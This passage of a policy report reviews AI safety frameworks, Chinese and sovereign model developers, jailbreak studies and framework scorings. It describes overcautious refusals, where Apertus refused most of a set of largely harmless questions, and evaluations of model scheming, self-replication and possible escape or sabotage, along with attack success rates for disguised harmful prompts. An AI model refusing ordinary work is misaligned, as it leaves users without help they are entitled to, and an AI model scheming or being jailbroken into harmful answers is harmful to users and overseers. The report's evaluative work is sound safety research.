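Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises, mostly through an industry body. The AI Industry Alliance published its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs the alliance's secretariat. Its head presented a revised text with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The revision added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025). The academy said it would work with the signatories to put the text into practice through public disclosure and testing.

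A shared commitment doesn't replace a company framework, because it can't specify which result would make a particular company withhold a particular model. Few companies went on to write their own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers that November and listed a framework for each of the five American companies, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

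Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, were still missing from Zhu's collection in September 2026. Having no frontier model is a weaker defence for a developer that releases one of the most capable open-weight models, because people who can't get unrestricted access to a better closed model may use the open one instead.

DeepSeek made no promise in Seoul, but its December 2026 policy covers when the company may release the weights of its most capable models, which TC260's grades can't determine. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each model with existing ones, separately for each danger.

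Any such comparison is difficult because the developer must choose which existing models to compare against. Suppose the best free model answers 40% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and each new open release improves on the last by five percentage points. After four releases, anyone can download a model that answers 60%, the same as Heron, although no release added more than five points. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep", and the company with the best open model contributes to it most directly.

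An open model can add risk even if an American company's closed, hosted model also answers 60% of the questions. The hosted model may have filters that block nearly all such questions, while anyone can get a copy of the open one without them. DeepSeek should therefore compare a new model with what a malicious user can get from existing ones, filters included. It should also keep one older model as a fixed reference, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

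### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The most detailed Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025). Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research laboratory, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains the method and applies it to Chinese and American models.

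The paper analyses each risk by the environment in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For Heron, the source would be a small group with science degrees and the capability would be laboratory troubleshooting. The environment could be a hosted service with filters or the group's own computer. The method is more directly relevant to a decision about open weights than TC260's grades are, because publishing the weights changes the environment while the other two elements stay the same.

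Each risk has two lines. The yellow line is an early warning, much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and the red line marks a risk that the authors consider intolerable. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can release a model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

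The report, from July 2025, covers seven areas, including collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. The other main results were:

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model reached the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled automated AI research | No model reached the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
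| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The authors could not rule out yellow for most models |

The biological result is the most awkward for open-weight developers. If a developer treats "cannot rule out" as a warning, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, most of these models needed controlled deployment, which is impossible once the weights are public. Either developers should have kept the weights of the open models private, or the yellow zone has to require less of open models than of hosted ones. However, the paper says that firmer conclusions need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests.

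The cyberattack result is now too old to be reassuring. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute measured, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have more than quadrupled in the 17 months since.

The laboratory has an interest in the outcome because it develops its own Intern models and helped write the lines it tested against. Its results may still be right, and a laboratory that wanted to flatter Chinese developers would probably not have put most models in the yellow zone for manipulation. But a test by someone who neither builds models nor helped write the lines would be stronger evidence, which matters most for a red line because the right response to crossing one is to stop.

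### The Chinese case for openness

Chinese developers defend open weights partly as a security measure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that cybersecurity teams can inspect the models, change them and use them for defence. Officials also worry about dependence on other countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), they regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a possible threat to national security.

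That worry is reasonable, because the American companies decide which defenders get their best cyber models first, and a Chinese hospital or power company can't count on being among them. With an open model, it doesn't have to depend on their decision. But this argument supports publishing models that help defenders more than attackers, and a developer has to test a model before release to know whether it does. The argument also doesn't apply to biology, because defenders can't repair a human body as quickly as a programmer can repair a browser.

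Officials also differ from Anthropic on pace. When state television asked about American executives' calls to slow the training of large models, Wen said that China has always given weight to both safety and development. Wen generally thinks safety measures should rise and fall with the risks that emerge as innovation continues. This resembles the if-then reasoning of the American frameworks, but open-weight developers have to apply it before release.

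## Safety tests of ten models, most of them sovereign

A developer can check whether a sovereign model refuses harmful requests before testing whether it could help with a weapon. In October 2025, Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University tested models from several countries for such refusals. They concluded that many sovereign projects had not kept pace with globally recognised safety standards.

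The researchers chose ten models from six countries, all released in 2024. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, from the American companies OpenAI and Meta, served as the comparison. The other eight, which fit the paper's definition of a sovereign model, were two from Mistral, two from Alibaba, South Korea's HyperCLOVA X and Exaone, and the Thai and Nordic adaptations of Llama3-8B. The researchers tested what the models knew about each country, then how easily an attacker could get harmful answers from them.

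### Local models and local knowledge

The knowledge test had 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table shows the percentage of questions the best local model answered correctly in each language other than English.

| Language | Local model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85 | 82 | 46 |
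| French | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 | 82 |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X | 72 | 88 | 38 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61 | 95 | 62 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46 | 73 | 47 |

Only Alibaba's Qwen beat GPT-4o on the exams for its own country. The Thai and Nordic models are much smaller than the leading models, so their lower scores are unsurprising. But each also scored about a point below Llama3-8B, the model it was adapted from, so the extra training seems to have added little of the knowledge these exams measure.

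Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' written answers and stories, without knowing which model had written them. The two Norwegian raters gave the Nordic model 1.8 out of 5 for how well its answers fitted Norwegian culture, and gave GPT-4o 5. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, the Korean model HyperCLOVA X scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o scored 4.3. Yet both Korean models advised guests to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding, which guests don't normally do. Two or three raters per country are too few to establish small differences between models, but the gap between the Nordic model and GPT-4o is large.

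These results matter for safety because cultural knowledge is the main reason governments give for paying for such models. Chae and colleagues argue that projects that pursue this goal without testing whether their models meet it may also neglect safety.

### How often the models gave harmful answers

For the safety test, the researchers chose ten harmful questions, two on each of five topics: crime, the abuse of vulnerable people, hatred of particular groups, dangerous advice (including on self-harm) and painful episodes in history. They used a standard attack tool to disguise each question in 75 ways, which produced 750 answers per model. They reported detailed results for nine models, adding a larger Llama3 but leaving out GPT-4o and HyperCLOVA X.

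| Model | Harmful answers to the 10 plain questions | Harmful answers to the 750 disguised ones | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 1 | 109 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 117 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 242 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 1 | 255 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | 1 | 274 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 2 | 426 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 | 461 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | 5 | 531 | 70.8% |
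| Ministral-8B (Mistral) | 2 | 552 | 73.6% |

Chae and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B with models from smaller companies with limited reach abroad, whose failure rates ran from about 32% to 74%. How much work each developer put into refusals is a more likely cause than company size or model size. The group of smaller companies includes Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, and the larger Qwen model failed almost twice as often as the smaller one.

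The comparison between sovereign and American models also relies on a single American company, Meta, because the study has no safety result for GPT-4o. The study shows that Meta had prepared its models well for this attack, but not that American models in general were safer.

A different attack can change the ranking. In 2026, the developers of the Swiss model Apertus tested seven models with another set of harmful requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate, at 39.2%. Chae and colleagues used a single attack method and acknowledge that others might give different results. Their 750 answers also come from only ten questions, which the paper prints in English, so the rates may not hold for questions in Thai or Norwegian.

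### How further training weakens refusals

According to figures from Chae and colleagues, the Thai model gave harmful answers 2.2 times as often as Llama3-8B, and the Nordic model 4.5 times as often, though they describe the rates as two to three times as high. The Nordic model also gave harmful answers to half of the plain questions, while Llama3-8B gave no harmful answers to them.

This can happen without either developer intending it. A chat model usually learns to refuse late in its training, from examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) builds on evidence that refusal depends on a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity. When a company then trains the model on ordinary Thai questions and answers, it changes the weights that produce those patterns. The new examples reward only helpful answers, so nothing in the training keeps the patterns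 in place. They drift, and the model answers harmful requests it used to refuse.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) offers a related explanation. Some model components carry signals for both refusing and making things up. Training on a harmless task reduces the activity of the components that produce invented answers, which also weakens refusals.

How much further training weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained seven chat models further on harmless datasets, three times for each model and dataset. Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for a single narrow task mostly changed that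 share by a few points. But one set of school mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, so a developer can't assume that harmless-looking data is safe.

This is a problem for regional developers, because broad instructions in the local language are what they need to teach a model. Runs that differed only in their random starting point also gave results up to 26 points apart, so a test of last month's version is weak evidence about this month's.

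The damage is at least partly repairable. The same experiments showed that a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, even after the model had stopped refusing them. *RefusalGuard* protects the refusal patterns during further training. In its tests, models were much safer afterwards and performed competitively on the new task.

The Nordic result has another possible explanation. Chae and colleagues compared AI Sweden's model with the version of Llama3-8B that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If AI Sweden started instead from Meta's raw model, which hadn't had that training, there were few refusals for further training to remove, and the fault was in not adding any. The remedy would be different, but users would face the same risk.

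### Weak refusals and dangerous capabilities

Chae and colleagues measured attack success rates, or how often the models gave harmful answers when prompted. They did not test the models' ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The capability thresholds in the American frameworks depend on how useful that help would be, so the results can't place any of the models above or below a threshold.

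Two invented models show how far apart the measures can be. Wren is a small regional model that answers most disguised requests but knows little biology. Heron, from the earlier example, is a strong model that almost always refuses. Suppose an attacker sends each of them 100 disguised questions about a failed laboratory procedure:

| | Wren | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 70 | 5 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 5% | 60% |
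| Correct answers the attacker gets | 3.5 | 3 |
| Correct answers if someone removes the refusals | 5 | 60 |

Wren's attack success rate is 14 times Heron's, but the hosted versions of the two models give an attacker about the same amount of help. If both developers publish their weights, only the last row matters, and Heron is 12 times as useful to the attacker. An uplift trial could find no danger in Wren, despite its attack success rate of 70%. If 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with a search engine and 10 of 50 succeed with Wren, its uplift is zero.

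Wren's weak refusals can still cause harm. A model needs no scientific skill to write abuse about an ethnic group or encourage someone to hurt themselves, and most of the topics Chae and colleagues chose are of this kind. For those harms, a rate of 70% is a serious fault regardless of the model's biology score.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) makes the same distinction. For CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks, it recommends measuring uplift rather than compliance with a company's rules, and building a separate baseline for each language. A Thai trial would compare the help a person gets from the model with what they can find by searching in Thai. This could matter for a sovereign model, because explaining published English material in Thai might really help someone who reads no English, although free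 translation tools already provide much of that help.

Such trials are rare. The Forum finds that tests for these dangers are mostly in English, partly because testing in another language requires people who are both fluent in it and expert in the weapons concerned.

### What tests in local languages have found

Tests of refusals and safety filters are much more developed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise in 2025 with government bodies from eight other jurisdictions, including South Korea's institute. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes their tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on five kinds of harm, and protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest area, especially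 outside English.

Many safety tests use another AI model to judge the answers, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In this exercise, the automated verdicts differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A developer that tests in its own language therefore needs native speakers to check at least a sample of the verdicts.

Two Indian studies seem to contradict each other. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five models, including Sarvam-M from the Indian company Sarvam AI, and reported that all five refused every unsafe request in every Indic language tested.

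Both results are less extreme than they look. If the 12.8% counts only prompts that got the same verdict in all 12 languages, it is a very strict measure. A model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would give the same verdict in all 12 only about 12% of the time. The perfect score comes from too few prompts to rule out occasional failures. *Inspect India Evals* proposes repeating the test with at least 80, but even 80 refusals out of 80 would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%.

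Southeast Asia now has better safety tools. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is a safety test in seven of the region's languages. Native speakers wrote or checked every item, and the test includes culturally specific cases that a translation from English would miss. *SEA-Guard* (2026) used it to compare filters that look for unsafe answers. On a scale that rewards catching unsafe answers and penalises false alarms, the SEA-Guard filters averaged about 79 out of 100, compared with 42 for Google's Model Armor. In Burmese, Model Armor did no better than chance at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

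The regional filters wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe answers, compared with a tenth for Google's. A bank might accept that rate, but in a public chatbot it would annoy many users.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Reports on newer sovereign models contain more safety evidence, but they measure different things.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from AI Singapore, reports *SEA-SafeguardBench* scores for models from the American chipmaker Nvidia before and after AI Singapore adapted them. The Thai and Nordic results showed the need for this comparison. The larger model's score rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil, from 21 to 35 in Malay and from 0 to 10 in Burmese. It barely changed in Thai and Vietnamese, and fell by about six points in Indonesian and three in Filipino. Further training can therefore improve safety in one language while weakening it in another, and an average would hide the losses.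 The scores measure only whether the model recognises unsafe text, and the experiments on further training showed that a model can recognise harm and still answer.

Sarvam AI trained its two newer models from scratch in India, with computing power from a government programme. In *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company describes safety training on both general and India-specific risks, including jailbreaks found by an automated system. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Nordic models. However, Sarvam AI's main benchmark tables cover knowledge, reasoning and agent tasks, but not refusals.

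The same tables show why Sarvam needs capability tests too. The larger model scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ahead of the 75.4% listed for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Sarvam can't assume that a model this good at science is too weak to be dangerous, although answering exam questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

The Swiss Apertus project has the most complete evidence. The report on its first version, *Apertus* (2025), explains that the team did not pursue resistance to jailbreaks, because anyone can remove such training from an open model. It left that protection to whoever runs the model. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report some progress since then on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

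| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, version 1.0 | 35.2% |
| Apertus 8B, version 1.5 | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B, version 1.0 | 31.9% |
| Apertus 70B, version 1.5 | 29.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B (United States) | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (China) | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (United States) | 39.2% |

The smaller Apertus almost always resists plain requests, with a failure rate of 1.3%, but jailbreaks written by people still succeed 31.5% of the time. The improvement came with many more unnecessary refusals. During the later stages of training, the smaller model went from refusing 3.6% of a set of difficult but mostly harmless questions to refusing 81.5%. Some of those questions deserve a refusal, but far fewer than four-fifths of them do, so the added caution often blocks ordinary users.

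The result for Alibaba's Qwen shows that a small open model can resist these attacks far better. Chae and colleagues count Qwen as a sovereign model, so the result also complicates any claim about sovereign models as a group. The gap in refusals has narrowed for some developers, but Apertus is still far behind the best open model of its size. Subtracting these figures from the Seoul results would not measure the change since 2024, because the requests and attacks were different.

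Apertus has made more progress on the question the Seoul study left open. Xu and colleagues regard limited capability, rather than refusals, as their main defence against misuse, and they tested that defence. They made copies of each candidate model with the refusals removed and asked them for help with weapons. The copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient for someone working at home, and none added anything to what is on the web. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland found the models of limited use for cyberattacks and well below other common open models. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. A bad enough result in the manual tests could have blocked the release.

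The Apertus 1.5 tests are close to what the American frameworks call for, on a public research budget, and they avoid the mistake of treating refusals as proof of safety. Their main weakness is that the team assumed an attacker making a weapon at home, and so left out the production of biological weapons, which needs special equipment. The large frameworks focus most on people who have some training and may have access to a laboratory. Leaving out such attackers is defensible for a model as limited as Apertus 1.5, but the team would need to include them if a later version became good at laboratory troubleshooting.

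## How independent scorers rate the frameworks

In December 2025, METR checked which of nine elements each of twelve frameworks contained, and found all nine in G42's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded how detailed and firm the same twelve frameworks were in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and gave G42's only 24%. The Future of Life Institute also grades what companies do, in an index it publishes twice a year, but the summer 2026 edition does not cover G42, NAVER or Cohere.

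### Counting the elements

METR collects the passages in which companies address each element and lists the companies that have it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. NAVER has five and Cohere four:

| Element | G42 | NAVER | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Weight security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
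| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | No |
| Full elicitation | Yes | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missing thresholds matter most because several other elements depend on them. A company that hasn't decided which capabilities would be dangerous has no clear point at which to strengthen its security or stop training. Nvidia is the only other company of the twelve without thresholds.

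A count like this is useful for finding gaps, but a single sentence counts as much as ten pages. METR doesn't present the count as a grade, and it warns on its list of company policies that including a document is not an endorsement.

### Grading how firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, the French organisation that, like METR, helped G42 write its framework. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

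- **Risk identification:** how a company finds known and unknown risks, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model needs more protection.
- **Risk treatment:** its security and safeguards, and how it checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

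Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers scored first, and two more checked the scoring for consistency across companies.

The table gives results from the 2026 revision, which differ slightly from the original results. All scores are for frameworks current in October 2025.

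| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | NAVER | Cohere | Median of all twelve | Best existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% | 18% | 54% |
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 7% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 8% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 18% | 7% | 20% | 75% |

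For the last column, the researchers took the highest score any company earned on each criterion. A developer that copied Amazon's description of its security measures, NAVER's board oversight and the top-scoring approach on every other criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Governance has the most room for improvement. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies mostly need to adopt what already exists. Risk analysis is harder. Even combined, the best existing practices score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for it.

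All twelve frameworks share some gaps. No company states its maximum acceptable risk as a probability of a given harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, and the lack of such a target made Astra's refusal rate hard to judge. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

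### One criterion in detail

For full marks on the evaluation frequency criterion, a company must retest its models with full elicitation both at fixed intervals and whenever training has scaled up by a set amount, and must justify its choice. Anthropic set both kinds of trigger and scored 100%. NAVER scored 90% for promising a test every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. G42 scored 50% and OpenAI 0%.

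METR still counts OpenAI as having this element, probably because METR's definition covers when tests happen as well as how often. A company can therefore qualify by promising to test before release.

Evaluation frequency makes up a quarter of the capability testing score, which is 40% of the monitoring score. Monitoring is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. Evaluation frequency is therefore worth 1.25% of the overall score (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25), and NAVER's 90% on this criterion contributes about 1.1 of the company's 10 points.

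Even that may be generous, because the schedule applied only to "frontier" systems, which NAVER may never have built. The researchers acknowledge that they check whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed, so a company could set a threshold too high for any dangerous model to reach and still score well.

A stronger example is Cohere's score on another criterion, giving priority to the most severe and probable risks. It scored 75%, the highest of the twelve, largely because it rates the likelihood and severity of each harm, but those ratings leave out biological weapons.

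### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains closest to their expertise, and the Institute averaged their grades.

Safety frameworks are one of the six domains. Another, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies have run on their leading models. The other four cover matters such as harm to users, research on extreme risks and the treatment of whistleblowers.

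| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Five of the nine companies did better on frameworks than on testing, and only Google DeepMind did better on testing. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a D- for frameworks without having published one, because the panel gave some credit for their safety teams and signed commitments. DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026, five months after the index, so its F doesn't reflect it.

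Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28.

The Institute concludes that the published frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who has the authority to decide. The panel objected that OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisers, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

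The index also reveals gaps that no framework would show. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the Institute selected, although most weapons thresholds concern uplift. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so any escape or sabotage during that period would have come before the testers had finished looking for such dangers.

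The Institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. As a result, Mistral is the only sovereign model developer outside China with a grade, and it came last. Most governments won't find their own national developer in the index.

### Why the scorings disagree about G42

G42's framework, like Anthropic's, addresses every subject on METR's list. Stelling and colleagues rank it third of twelve, ten points behind Anthropic's. The two results are compatible because G42's framework develops only some of the subjects in detail.

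G42 scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to AI risk, and no other company scored above 25% on that criterion. It also scored 90%, the highest of the twelve companies, for describing the level of security that each capability would require. But it scored only 25% for its policy on halting development, and zero both for assigning each risk to a named owner and for evidence that its safeguards are good enough. METR's list has no separate entry for risk owners or for such evidence.

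The other companies whose frameworks include all nine elements also scored low, from 18% for Microsoft to 34% for Anthropic.

G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI advised G42 and then graded it. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Even if the grading were fair, a company that wrote its framework with SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria, and G42 leads Meta by only three points and Google DeepMind by four.

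The Institute's index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain, although the Institute's panel sets its own grades. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two ratings of a framework is not fully independent confirmation.

The scorers don't always agree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall and slightly ahead on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because they focus on explicit commitments. Meta described in detail how its models might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorers also consider research and published test results, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

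### Scoring text is not scoring practice

A company can score well for commitments it hasn't carried out. xAI committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, which is a published summary of a model's tests. G42 scored 90% for its commitment to outside audits, but eight months later it was still only planning them.

Stelling and colleagues found that 16 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, so those leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies. But the researchers also suggest that smaller companies can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out, an explanation that fits G42's missing audits.

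A developer missing from the scorings may still have done safety testing. The Apertus 1.5 team carried out weapons tests that many larger developers skip, but none of the three scorings includes the team.

The researchers reply that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper or model card may describe something a company did only once. Grading everything a company publishes would also favour large companies, which publish more. This is a good defence of comparing frameworks, but a high score still isn't evidence of safety. The researchers accept that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company that writes little is careful, or whether one that writes well is careless.

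The Institute's index comes closer to measuring practice, but the Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it.

### Whether the criteria suit AI

Another objection is that SaferAI's criteria favour the kind of risk management used for nuclear plants and aircraft. These change slowly, and their operators have decades of accident records, whereas AI models change every few months. Anthropic dropped its fixed lists of controls because it found them too rigid. Some critics also argue that strict commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk.

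Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose a demanding standard to show how far AI companies are from the norms of other dangerous industries. They add that flexible wording is useful when a framework is meant to help a company learn, but gets in the way when outsiders use it to hold the company to account. They find that current frameworks are better suited to learning.

The reply works well for governance, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its rules whatever the hazard. It also works for firm wording, because California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework but can hardly penalise it for failing to do something it only said it "may" do.

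Scoring works less well for numerical limits on risk. Nobody can yet confidently estimate how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, so a company could gain marks by publishing a figure it could not check. Numerical targets for safeguards are more realistic, because testers can measure how often a jailbreak succeeds.

### Scores for documents that have changed

Several of the scores are for frameworks that no longer apply. METR and Stelling et al. both assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, the fifth version since February. Google DeepMind and NAVER have also published new versions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now covers loss of control, which METR did not list among the risks in Meta's earlier document. Of the six companies in the table of scores, only OpenAI, G42 and Cohere still seem to have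 the framework the researchers graded.

NAVER's score is probably too high now. The 2026 version of its framework no longer sets a fixed schedule for tests, which was the basis for its 90% on evaluation frequency. It also no longer states a rule for withholding a release, which was one of the five elements METR had counted.

Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so that they can grade new versions on the same scale. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks on several criteria when regraded. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated "substantially accelerating" AI progress with a doubling of the pace, but deleted this from the new version. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that would review decisions with thephrase "appropriate governance function".

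An overall score can still hide an important change. Anthropic's grade for its framework in the Institute's index rose from C+ to B- between December and July, even though the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally during that time. The panel criticised that decision but praised the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review.

The same change would only slightly lower Anthropic's score from Stelling and colleagues. Their criterion on halting development is worth 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had earned half of that. Losing all of it would lower the company's total by about 1.6 points, less than it could gain by appointing a management risk committee and giving each risk an owner. Readers who care most about whether a company will halt development should therefore check that criterion's score separately.

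## Which requirements a smaller developer can meet

A small laboratory could earn many of the marks that NAVER and Cohere missed with a few weeks of careful writing. Other requirements need biologists, classified knowledge or a guarded building. Few developers publish what their safety work costs, but its main ingredients are clear:

| Requirement | Main cost | Needs secret information? | Within a small developer's reach? |
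|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy with a named decision-maker | A few weeks of staff time | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Logs and someone on call | No | Yes, for services it hosts |
| Public benchmarks | Computing and an engineer or two | No | Yes |
| Filters and monitoring | Extra computing for every answer | Only for weapons filters | Mostly, for services it hosts |
| Expert tests and uplift trials | Specialists, volunteers, a laboratory | Often | Only with outside help |
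| Weight security against states | Isolated networks, special hardware, vetted staff | Sometimes | No |

### From a written policy to benchmark scores

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the free template based mainly on the European Code, supplies much of a policy's text. It covers cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and manipulation, and leaves gaps for the developer to fill. METR warns that the suggested protections may not be enough. A small developer could also copy promises it doesn't have the staff to keep. Naming the person who can stop a release costs nothing, although directors may dislike giving up that power.

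Incident reporting needs logs, a public contact address and someone to answer messages. Keeping someone on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time posts, because a week has 168 hours and most people work about 40. A small team can share an on-call rota instead, since the shortest European deadline for a first report is two days.

Benchmarks are cheap to run. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that one full attempt by a model to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. A hundred attempts would therefore cost about £6,500. Building the simulated network and bringing out the model's full ability cost more. The tests must also be isolated from the internet, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment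 on its own computers without owning a frontier model.

METR's template also supplies thresholds. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. For biology, the developer compares its model's benchmark scores with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose makers all added protections because the models might have reached a similar threshold. If the scores are close, the developer presumes that its own model has reached the biology threshold.

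A smaller developer can easily make the biology comparison, but the comparison has become strict. All three models date from 2025, and Sarvam AI's larger model has beaten Claude 4 Sonnet, released with Opus 4, on graduate-level science questions. A good sovereign model could now reach the biological threshold, where the template rules out publishing the weights. Better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, could overturn the presumption that the model has reached the threshold, but the developer can afford a trial less easily than any other test.

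### Expert tests and uplift trials

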